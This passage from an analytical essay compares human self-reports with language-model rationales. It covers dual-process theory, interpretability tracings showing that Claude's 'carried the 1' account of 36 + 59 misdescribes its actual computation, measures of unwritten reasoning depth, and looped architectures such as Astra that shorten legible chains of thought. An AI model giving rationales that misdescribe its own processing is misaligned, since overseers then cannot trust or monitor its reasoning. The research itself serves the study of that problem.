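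Evans and Stanovich had already answered much of this in 2013. They agree that the features in the long lists don't reliably occur together, but say that a distinction between types needs only one feature that reliably separates them. Pennycook and colleagues (2018) likewise reply to Melnikoff and Bargh that current theorists have explicitly rejected the view they attack. This answers the objection about the 64 combinations, but if speed and lack of awareness don't define Type 1 processing, an experimenter can't conclude from a fast answer, or from a person's inability to recall any steps, that no deliberation took place. The bat-and-ball problem is also still hard to reconcile with the idea that Type 1 processing runs whenever its trigger appears, because here the trigger seems to include the person's own goal.

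Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also object that intuition and deliberation can use the same rules. A fielder can catch a high ball by watching it and adjusting his running speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant. He doesn't need to calculate the ball's path, and players do this without thinking. Sailors learn the same rule deliberately. If another boat stays at a constant angle, the two boats are on course to collide, and the sailor should turn.

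Evans and Stanovich accept that rules can describe both kinds of thinking, but deny that this shows a single mechanism, since any process a computer can model follows rules in some sense. They point to other evidence, such as brain imaging and the finding that cognitive ability predicts success mainly when a problem requires people to override an intuition. The commentary *Only One?* (2013) replies that their default-interventionist model looks much like the single-process model they oppose.

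Whether explicit steps took place matters more here than the number of types, and De Neys says the case for logical intuitions holds on either view. But the claim about shared rules bears on the argument from absence, because if people use a rule, a rationale could report it. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer distinguish following a rule, which requires a mental representation of it, from merely conforming to one, as a falling apple conforms to Newton's laws. Suppose a fielder says "I kept the angle constant". His sentence describes how he caught the ball if he followed the rule, but only what an observer would see if he merely conformed to it. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer believe that intuitive judgments involve rule-following, but acknowledge that psychologists have not settled whether people reason by rules or by similarity to remembered cases.

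### When practice removes the steps

Many skills require deliberation only at first. De Neys's example is 3 × 10. An eight-year-old who is learning to multiply may add 10 and 10 to get 20, then add another 10. An adult just knows that the answer is 30, but if someone asks why, the adult may well say that 10 + 10 + 10 is 30. This rationale correctly justifies the answer and probably describes how the adult once worked it out, but it doesn't describe what the adult just did.

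Evans and Stanovich classify both rules practised until they are automatic and processes that never involved explicit steps as Type 1, so two equally quick answers can have very different histories. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer describe a pianist who at first has to attend to the rules of the music and later follows the same rules with little awareness of them, and they also mention skills that people learn by watching others and never put into words. People who learned by watching have no old instructions to recite, but a pianist who recites hers may be describing something that still goes on without attention.

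In sports experiments that Kruglanski and Gigerenzer cite, attending to the sequence of movements in their swing made experienced golfers less accurate and novices more accurate. Experienced handball players made better decisions when they had no time to think than when they could study a scene for 45 seconds. If experts still worked through the steps as novices do, attending to them should not interfere, so practice seems to change how they perform the task. The expert may run the same sequence without supervision, or may have merged it into a single movement. With 3 × 10, the adult may also recall the answer without adding tens. The adult's explanation would be step-faithful only if some form of the addition still takes place.

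### A test for language models

With people, an experimenter has to use deadlines and dot patterns to discourage steps held in mind. With a language model it is enough to prevent written steps, because by definition a model deliberates only in text. The experimenter asks for the answer alone, and then puts the same question again and lets the model write a chain of thought first. A task is intuitive for a model if its direct answers are about as accurate as its answers after a chain of thought. In symbols, the gain from writing is

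> gain = accuracy after a chain of thought − accuracy of direct answers

and the task is intuitive for the model if the gain is close to zero. The direct answers must also be well above chance. A model that gets 3% of questions right either way has no gain, but only because it can't do the task.

Suppose that two models, one small and one large, each judge 200 film reviews and solve 200 problems like the bakery one. These results are invented:

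| Model and task | Direct answers correct | Correct after a chain of thought | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, reviews | 184 (92%) | 186 (93%) | 1 point |
| Small, bakery problems | 24 (12%) | 156 (78%) | 66 points |
| Large, reviews | 190 (95%) | 190 (95%) | 0 points |
| Large, bakery problems | 176 (88%) | 180 (90%) | 2 points |

Film reviews are intuitive for both models, but the same bakery problems are intuitive only for the large one. Whether a task requires deliberation therefore depends on the model, just as 3 × 10 requires deliberation from the eight-year-old but not from the adult. A claim that a task is intuitive needs to name the model and describe the task precisely, since a model that can add two-digit numbers directly might need to write out the working for ten-digit ones. Such claims can also go out of date when a new model arrives.

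To judge whether the gain is close enough to zero, the experimenter can sort the questions as Bago and De Neys sorted their trials, because the model answers each one twice. Say the large model gets 170 bakery problems right both times, 10 right only with a chain, 6 right only directly, and 14 wrong both times. The gain is (10 − 6) / 200, or 2 points. Its standard error is also about 2 points, so the gain could easily be chance. Of the 180 problems the model gets right with a chain, it also gets 170 (94%) right directly. If the small model gets 22 problems right both times, that is 22 of the 156 it gets right with a chain, or 14%.

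Sorting the questions also guards against a misleading average. A model could score 90% both with and without a chain of thought, even if the chain corrected 15 answers and made 15 others wrong. The task would count as intuitive, but the model could not have given those 15 corrected answers directly. For a claim about a particular rationale, the individual question matters more than the average.

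The test has a clear advantage over the human experiments because an experimenter can read a model's reply and discard it if it contains any working. Bago and De Neys could never be certain that people had not done some quick working before the deadline. But a model's direct answer may still come from steps inside the forward pass, and a model that can answer directly may still use its chain of thought to calculate when it writes one. Emmons and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between chain of thought as rationalization, for an answer the model could reach without it, and as computation, which the model needs to reach the answer.

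## Whether a quick answer has steps inside it

The argument from absence assumes that an intuitive answer involves no steps of any kind. Researchers can partly check this in language models by recording and altering what happens between the question and the answer.

### How many steps fit in one forward pass

Because information moves up through the layers, a model that answers the bakery problem directly could compute the 168 rolls in its early layers, the 150 good rolls a few layers later, and the 65 dollars near the top. But a single multiplication may take several layers, so a forward pass can perform only a short sequence of dependent steps.

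*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a model can carry out without passing through something people can read, such as a written token. Each operation is small, like adding or multiplying two numbers, and operations that can happen at the same time don't lengthen the chain. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their subtotals. Adding n numbers has a depth of about log₂ n. By this count, the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion parameters, has a depth of at most 4,490, and the largest, with 27 billion, has a depth of at most 11,662.

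That doesn't mean thousands of steps of reasoning. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a variant of the measure, and the web version from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where they work, gives an approximation for an ordinary model:

> depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

Here d is how many numbers represent each token, n is how many tokens the text has, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a model with 60 layers, d = 4,096 and n = 131,072, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82, for a total of 4,920. Most of this total comes from adding up long lists of numbers inside each layer. A step like "14 × 12 = 168" would use many such operations, so the number of layers is probably a more realistic ceiling on the steps of reasoning in one pass.

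The ceiling limits the number of steps that can follow one another, not the total amount of work. A model can run a vast number of computations in parallel in every layer, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to struggle only when each step depends on the result of another, as in planning a long series of actions.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A model may have room for steps in a quick answer without taking them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They built an approximate copy of its workings out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to something people can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated which others as the model produced its answer. Because the copy is imperfect, they treated each tracing as a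 hypothesis and tested it by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Researchers call this a two-hop question because it combines the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. In the tracing, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", suggesting that the model did not just recall a similar sentence it had memorised. When the experimenters suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, while the features for naming a capital barely changed.

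Then they replaced the intermediate result by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. So the model represented the state internally, and its answer depended on which state it represented.

Suppose someone then asks the model for its reasons and it writes, "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." This rationale would be step-faithful, even though the model wrote no steps before answering. It would be incomplete, because Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps. Still, one clear case like this refutes the claim that intuitive answers never have steps.

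A model can also use an intermediate result when it answers an arithmetic problem directly. Given (4 + 5) * 3, the model answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards saying "9", but other features indicate that the expression continues, and the model multiplies the 9 by 3. The bakery problem would need a longer chain of such steps.

### What the model did with 36 + 59

The tracing for 36 + 59 found two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the total. Features for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activated a feature for a sum near 92. The other path worked out the last digit exactly, using what Lindsey and colleagues call a lookup table feature. This feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths then combined to give 95, the number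 ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

This is the sum for which Claude, when asked, described the school method of carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the computation of 95 in the conversation where it gave that account, and found the same kinds of features as before. Line by line, the comparison looks like this:

| What the model wrote | What the tracing found |
| --- | --- |
| 6 + 9 = 15 | A lookup from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "ends in 5" |
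| Carried the 1 | No corresponding step |
| 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | A rough estimate of the whole sum |

The first line is close. The model did combine the two last digits, but the feature represents only the final 5, not the full 15. There is good evidence that this lookup affects the model's output. The same feature is active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the experimenters replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

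The rest of the account describes a different method. In the school method, the tens digit can't be computed until the carry is known, whereas in the tracing, the size of the sum comes from a path that runs in parallel with the one for the last digit and doesn't depend on it. So the argument from absence is wrong about this case, because there was a process with parts in a definite order, but its conclusion is still mostly right, because the rationale described another process.

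It is unclear how far these two cases generalise. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say their successes show that such mechanisms exist, not how common they are. Even a successful tracing captures only a small part of what the model does. The untraced part could in principle include a carry, although the two paths already explain the answer without one.

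### How much models can do without writing

Tracing is slow, so other researchers measure what models can answer directly and infer what must have happened inside them. This inference is risky with well-known facts, because the combined question may have appeared in the training data. To rule that out, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. That success is good evidence of an unwritten step, because nobody could have published the combination.

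*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found models often retrieve the intermediate item correctly but don't use it in later layers. A representation of Texas inside a model would therefore be weak evidence, on its own, that the model took an intermediate step. The swap to California is much better evidence, because the answer changed with it.

For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote new questions that chain natural facts in unusual combinations. One question was to name the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union matches the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got this right without writing anything first. Always guessing the most common answer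 would score under 5% on these questions.

Greenblatt also tried adding filler after the question, in the form of the numbers from 1 to 300. The filler contains no information about the problem, but it helped:

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

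GPT-4, an older model, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt supplied the start of its reply and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

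Counting to 300 probably helps with state flowers because each filler token passes through all the layers and can look back at the question, which gives the model room to do more work in parallel. The filler hardly lengthens the possible chain of dependent steps, since doubling the length of the text adds only 1 to each layer's 82 in the formula above. It may let a model try several recalls at once, or make each one more reliable, but the third hop still depends on the result of the second.

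Greenblatt's other results partly fit this picture. Models are better at adding the answers to several separate questions, which they can look up in parallel, than at chaining the same number of hops, but the gap was smaller than Greenblatt had expected. When the prompt included tables of all the facts and repeated both the tables and the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly and got over 75% of four-hop questions right. Four hops evidently fit within its layers, so the near-chance scores on four natural facts must have more to do with the difficulty of recalling each fact partway through a pass.

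Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) tested how long a math problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, measured by the time a person would need. Opus 4.5 solved half of the problems that would take a typical entrant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, about 3.5 minutes, and this time had been doubling about every 9 months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the exact number. These were leading models at the end of 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

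A problem that takes a person 3.5 minutes usually involves several written lines. If a model solves it in one pass, some results inside the pass probably depend on others, but they may not be the results a person would write down. In the addition example, a model can reach the same answer as a person by an unfamiliar method.

### Recurrent depth and OpenAI's Astra

The limit on dependent steps holds only if information passes through the layers once per token. A model with recurrent depth, or looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before writing each token. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its stack of 22 blocks twice, so it stores the parameters of 22 blocks but has a depth of 44. Ouro runs 48 blocks four times, for a depth of 192. Extra loops allow more dependent steps per token, much as extra layers would.

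In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra, then about to be released, uses looping. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka considers looping highly likely but notes that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it, and that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with up to twice as many ordinary blocks as GPT-4.

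Astra still writes chains of thought, but they have become shorter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes them as less informative than those of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and finds that Astra seems to have less need to put its reasoning into words. Redwood Research calls the cause unclear, though it thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth playing a significant part. Better training could also let a model do more within the same depth.

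If looping spreads, the number of unwritten steps may become an adjustable setting. Huginn, an experimental model, was trained with up to 32 loops and could run with 64. With the same parameters, a model might then solve a problem without written steps at one setting but need a written chain at another. Redwood Research equates doubling a model's depth through looping with years of ordinary growth, because open models have gained depth so slowly.

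### Choosing the grain

If a quick answer can have steps inside it, whether a rationale matches them depends on how much detail we require. No written rationale could list thousands of additions and multiplications, but "I added the two numbers" is so general that it fits any method that gives the right total.

The neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to sort such descriptions in the book *Vision* (1982). Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information:

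- The computational level covers what the system computes, and why.
- The level of representation and algorithm covers how it represents the inputs and outputs, and by what procedure it gets from one to the other.
- The level of implementation covers how physical parts carry out the procedure.

One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the first level, it does addition. At the second, it might represent numbers in decimal and add the last digits first, carrying when their sum exceeds 9, or it might use binary and a different procedure. It would print the same receipts either way.

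Claude's rationale for 36 + 59 is true at the level of the function, since the model did compute the sum, but false at the level of the algorithm, except for the part about combining the last digits. The rationale for Austin would be true at both levels, because the model went from city to state and then from state to capital.

Outputs alone are often not enough to tell the levels apart. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define depth for the function that a network computes, rather than for the operations inside it, because many different circuits can compute the same function. Mistakes are sometimes more revealing. Someone who uses the school method and forgets to carry will get 85 for 36 + 59, but won't make this mistake with 52 + 33, which needs no carry. A solver who combines a rough size with an exact last digit could get 52 + 33 wrong, because if the rough estimate is 80, 75 and 85 are equally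 close to it. This is only an illustration, and real errors would have messier causes.

The carrying correctly explains why 95 is the right answer. But "carried the 1" is in the past tense and describes a procedure, so it is reasonable to judge it as a claim about the algorithm. If we excused it as a loose way of saying "I added", almost no rationale with a correct answer could be unfaithful.

The fairest level of detail for judging a rationale is therefore the one it uses. If it mentions an intermediate result, something in the process should represent that result, and changing that representation should change the answer accordingly. "Dallas is in Texas" passes this test, because replacing the internal representation of Texas with that of California changed the answer to Sacramento. It doesn't matter how many layers the step took or which features represented Texas. "Carried the 1" fails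 the test, as far as anyone has been able to trace.

### When the order is wrong at every grain

Describing the process in more or less detail can make a rationale faithful only if, at some level of detail, the process has stages that match the written steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found signs that the stages can fail to match even for questions that look like chains of steps. They used questions of two to four hops that two small models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, answered correctly. To see what a layer contained, they copied its internal state into a separate prompt and read what the model then wrote. They recorded the earliest layer from which each intermediate item and the final answer could be read this way.

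If the model works hop by hop, the first intermediate item should appear in an earlier layer than the answer. It did on two-hop questions, but on four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2 on average and the first intermediate item at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers retrieve many related facts at once, including some from later hops, and that deeper layers then select the answer. A rationale that presents the hops of such a question as successive steps could therefore give the wrong order.

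The evidence for this is only suggestive. The third intermediate item in Llama 3 still came slightly before the answer, at layer 4.1. In GPT-J, the answer to four-hop questions came after all three intermediate items in the unfiltered results. Being able to read an answer from an early layer also doesn't show that the answer is fixed by then. The same is true when a probe finds the answer early in a written chain. The answer in the early layer could be a guess from association that later layers confirm.

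The film review is a more natural case of many influences without a sequence. A very simple judge might give each telling word a weight, say −2 for "slow", +3 for "superb" and +2 for "grinning", and call the review positive if the total is above zero. The total here is 3. The judge could add the two words of praise and then subtract the complaint (5 − 2 = 3), combine "slow" with "superb" to get 1 and then add 2 for "grinning", or add all three at once.

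All three compute the same function, and in each the praise outweighs the complaint. Only the first contains a quantity corresponding to "the praise", a total of 5 that the judge then compares with the complaint. A rationale might describe noting the complaint, gathering the praise and weighing one against the other. For the other two, that rationale has the right verdict and the right words, but its sequence of steps isn't true at any level of detail. The order and grouping are wrong, and they are all that the sequence adds to a list of words.

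A real model is more complicated, because it has to recognise words before it can respond to phrases, and "but" may change how much the complaint counts. Its forward pass will therefore have stages of some kind, but they may not match the steps in the rationale. A person who recognises the tone of a review at a glance may also go through stages that differ from the explanation they give, though nobody can swap out the parts of that judgment to check.

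The weights don't depend on when each word is added, so "superb" counts for more than "slow" under all three ways of adding.

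## What people can report about how they reached a judgment

Most people can give their mother's maiden name at once, but if someone asks how they came up with it, they can only say that it came to them. When asked why they like someone or why they took a job, though, they usually have reasons ready. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made what amounts to a human version of the argument from access. They argued that people are aware of a quick judgment but not of the process behind it, so the reasons they give for it are guesses based on general ideas about why people judge as they do.

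Psychologists vary some factor in the situation, check whether people's judgments change, and see whether people mention that factor when they explain themselves. Hint tests on language models have the same design. Psychologists use this method because nobody can replace part of a person's thought the way Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California inside Claude.

### Stockings and detergent

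Nisbett and Wilson ran what looked like a consumer survey in shops. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings, asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and then asked why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people through the smell of the garments.

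So position made a difference, and the explanations left it out. It is less clear that they were otherwise wrong. In a 2014 review, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that many supposed cases of unconscious influence rest on weak measures of awareness. A good measure should be reliable, cover the information people used, be taken soon enough for them to remember it, and be sensitive enough to detect whatever they know. By this standard, position is the wrong thing to ask about. A shopper may go from left to right and switch to each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the last. This shopper will tend to end up on the right while thinking only about quality, and will report quality as the reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection, that the stocking study tests whether people know what caused their decision process, which is different from observing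 the process itself.

These replies limit what the result shows, but they don't overturn it. Shoppers who report comparing the pairs for quality may be right that they did so, but the stockings were identical, so something else decided the choice, and the shoppers apparently didn't know what it was. Some may have suspected it but didn't say so. Nisbett and Wilson allow that people could have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, go further and conclude that the data do not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that tell participants what the experimenter expects.

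In another study, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name something of a given kind, such as a detergent. "Ocean" and "moon" were meant to bring the brand Tide to mind. Averaged over eight such cues, memorising the pair raised the frequency of the target answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but hardly any gave them as a reason. They said that Tide is the best-known detergent, that their mother uses it, or that they like the box.

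The doubling doesn't prove that any particular student was wrong. If 10% would give the target answer without a cue, then about half of the 20% who gave it after a cue would have done so anyway, and "my mother uses Tide" may fully explain their answer. It may partly explain the others' answers, because the cue could have helped a familiar brand come to mind. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their cues may have been necessary for an answer without being sufficient. They got better evidence by asking students directly about the cues. About a third said that the words had probably affected them, but these reports didn't match the real effects. For some target words nobody reported an influence, and for one, the number who reported an influence was 244% of the number probably influenced.

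### Explaining oneself as an observer would

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a judgment by considering which causes would be plausible. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may only have considered why people generally enjoy parties and then checked that their worst enemies weren't there. People take these ideas about causes from their culture, experience, or a loose sense that two things go together. If this is right, an outsider with the same ideas should give the same explanations.

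Nisbett and Bellows tested this prediction by asking women to read the file of a woman who was applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details. The file might or might not mention that the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and some readers expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. A separate group of observers never saw the file and simply guessed how such details would affect them. The correlations were:

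| Rating | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

The readers were almost exactly right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers (.98). On the other three ratings, the readers' reports bore little relation to the real effects and still closely resembled the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson therefore suggest that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than one from an observer who knows only the general situation.

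These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each one compares averages for just five details, so the low figures are very imprecise, and individual readers may have known what swayed them even if the averages don't show it. Critics who reanalysed the study found clear evidence that readers had some access to what had influenced them. Adair and Spinner also consider agreement with observers a confounded test, because a reader who remembers correctly will agree with an observer who guesses well. Later experiments have found that people report fairly accurately how much weight they give to different features in a choice.

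The ratings of intelligence show how a rationale can be accurate without special access. A reader who says that the applicant's credentials raised her rating is right, even if she worked this out as an observer would. A reader of the film review who says that "superb" counted in its favour is also right, and anyone who knows English could have guessed that. For factor-faithfulness, access therefore matters most when an influence is hard to guess, like the position of a pair of stockings. Steps are usually harder to guess than factors. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would fit Nisbett and Wilson's theory well, since anyone would give the same account of how people add.

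### Rationalization and confabulation

*Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) defines rationalization as taking an action one has already performed and concocting the beliefs or desires that would have made it rational. People often then adopt these as their own. A confabulation is a false account of one's own reasons that the speaker believes. Someone who claims to have eaten the last biscuit to spare everyone else the embarrassment is rationalizing, but if they know they just wanted it, they are making an excuse, not confabulating. Some clinicians use "rationalization" more narrowly. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) quotes a psychiatric definition that requires the explanation to be incorrect and also reassuring or self-serving. That would exclude most explanations of why one pair of stockings is best.

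In 1975, Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans described a clear case of rationalization in Wason's selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Evans and Stanovich count this work among the origins of dual-process theory. In one version of the task, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and four cards show B, G, 3 and 7. The rule is "If there is a B on one side, there is a 3 on the other." The right choice is B and 7, because only a B paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. According to Dixon's *Wason Task Studies*, under 10% of people get such problems right. Many choose B and 3, the cards that the rule mentions.

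When the rule is changed to "If there is a B on one side, there is not a 3 on the other," people still tend to choose B and 3, which is now correct. Wason and Evans asked people to explain their choices under both kinds of rule. With the negative rule, people typically said they were looking for a card that would prove the rule false, which is the correct logic. With the original rule, the same people said they were trying to prove it true. If they had chosen by looking for a counterexample under the negative rule, they should have been able to do so under the original one. Wason and Evans concluded that people were drawn to the cards named in the rule and then found a justification that fitted.

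A follow-up experiment told separate groups that different solutions were correct and asked them to justify the one they had been given. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they got, and were generally very confident in those reasons. This shows how easily people can argue backwards from an answer, but it isn't confabulation, because they weren't explaining a choice of their own. The 1975 explanations are better evidence of confabulation, since people were saying why they had chosen certain cards. Even there, confabulation is inferred from a pattern of choices, because nobody could see what had drawn a particular person to the 3.

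With some neurological patients, experimenters do know the cause. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain. In most people the left half controls speech, and after the operation a picture shown briefly on the left side of the visual field reaches only the right half. The neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. They then asked him why. The half of his brain that controlled speech had not received the picture of the snow, and he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

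The patient's explanation of the shovel is a confabulation by any standard. The experimenters knew why he had chosen it, his account was wrong, and he seems to have believed it. But surgery had removed his access to the cause, so although the case shows that a speaker may confabulate without that access, it doesn't show how often healthy people lack it.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

Hall, Johansson and colleagues wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but that no research programme was continuing its experimental work. The same group had devised a card trick to fill this gap. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed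 to the face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the 15 trials, he used a hidden card to hand them the other photograph instead.

People spotted only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even when the experimenters counted suspicions that came up in later interviews. People who caught one switch were on their guard afterwards. Without the trials that followed a first detection, the figures fall to 8.2% and 20.4%, according to Petitmengin and colleagues. People were no more likely to notice a switch when the two faces were less alike. Among those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed a switch if there had been one.

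Participants then explained choices they hadn't made. Independent raters, who didn't know which photographs had been switched, found these explanations as detailed, confident and emotional as those for real choices. Some people mentioned a feature that only the substituted face had, which cannot have been why they chose the other one. A few mentioned something true only of the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn-looking woman. The stocking study shows a mismatch between explanations and influences across a group, whereas Johansson and colleagues could identify particular people whose explanations were false.

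They also suggest that ordinary explanations may be no better, because the two kinds sounded so similar. That would be a large step, because someone who mistakes the wrong photograph for the one they chose is explaining a choice they never made, and can have no accurate memory of it. Explaining that choice fluently doesn't show whether they would explain a real one accurately. Some philosophers suggest that the new photograph may even change the person's preference. On that view, people correctly explain their current preference but don't notice that it has changed.

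The detection rate also depends on the measure, as Newell and Shanks would expect. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that participants would probably have reported more of the switches if asked about them on every trial, but the researchers wanted to know what people notice when they have no reason to be suspicious.

Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment but changed how they asked people about their choices. For two of the three switched choices, people explained themselves in the usual way. For the third, the experimenter returned the photograph face down and began an interview designed to take the person back to the moment of choosing, with questions about what they had seen, heard and felt. When the person drifted into general justifications, the interviewer led them back to that moment. People detected the switch in 80% of these cases. In the original experiment, the group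 with unlimited time to choose, which is the fairest comparison, detected 28% after the correction for earlier detections.

Petitmengin and colleagues take this as evidence that people can access their decision processes with expert help. The change in detection is large, but people can detect a switch by remembering the face they chose, without knowing why they preferred it. The interview also let them recall the original face before they saw the wrong one. Afterward, a person could be certain which woman they had chosen and still be mistaken about whether they chose her for her smile or her hair.

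### Which processes people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, use a model of memory to explain both the good and the bad reports. People can report what they have attended to, because it was in short-term memory (roughly, working memory). They can't recall what never entered it or left it without being memorised, so if asked about it, they will infer an answer.

Their example is arithmetic. An adult who adds 3 and 4 retrieves the 7 directly and has nothing further to report. An adult who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head has to hold intermediate results in mind, such as a carried 3 and the 315 that comes from 7 × 45, before reaching 765. They can report these results while they work or immediately afterwards. The model therefore predicts that people will report deliberation well and automatic processes poorly. In the bakery problem, anyone who worked out the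 answer in their head should be able to report "168 rolls". A person who sees at once that the film review is positive may have no intermediate steps to recall.

The evidence for accurate reports comes mostly from tasks with explicit rules. In one study that Ericsson and Simon cite, people sorted cards and gave a reason for each decision, and the reason fitted the decision in all but 2 of 1,962 trials. In another, people stated a rule and then placed a card where they had said they would in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. A report can fit behaviour without being its cause, but a rule stated before a card is placed can't be a guess made afterwards to explain that placement.

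Ericsson and Simon argue that Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked for things people could not have remembered. After an experiment with electric shocks, for example, an interviewer asked participants why they had taken more shock than average. Nobody had compared themselves with the average while taking the shocks, so the question invited speculation. Long delays before questioning are another problem, though not in the stocking study, where interviewers asked immediately. Ericsson and Simon recommend asking people to report whatever they remember of a specific occasion. Someone who remembers nothing may still say yes when asked "Did you use this subgoal?", whereas a person who mentions the subgoal unprompted has probably used it. Asking people to explain themselves while they work can also direct their attention to new things and so change the judgment they are trying to describe.

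The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they were attending to and often know the intermediate results of their thinking, but don't count this as access to the process. An acquaintance told them that he had recalled his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname, which was the same. Nisbett and Wilson object that this doesn't explain how he recalled his uncle's surname. But a rationale doesn't have to explain how each step works to be step-faithful. If he did think of his uncle's surname first and it led him to the answer, his account is correct at the level of detail he chose.

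This disagreement matters less for intuitive answers, which involve no explicit intermediate results to remember. Ericsson and Simon defend verbal reports of deliberation, and their model supports the premise that people can't observe what produces a quick answer.

### Missing reports and missing steps

None of these experiments tests whether a quick judgment had steps. A shopper who compared four pairs of stockings one after another and a shopper who took them in at a glance could both choose the rightmost pair and not mention its position. The split-brain patient's case shows more clearly that a process can occur without the person being able to report it. Something in the right half of his brain connected snow with a shovel, though he couldn't say so. We don't know whether it did this in one association or several.

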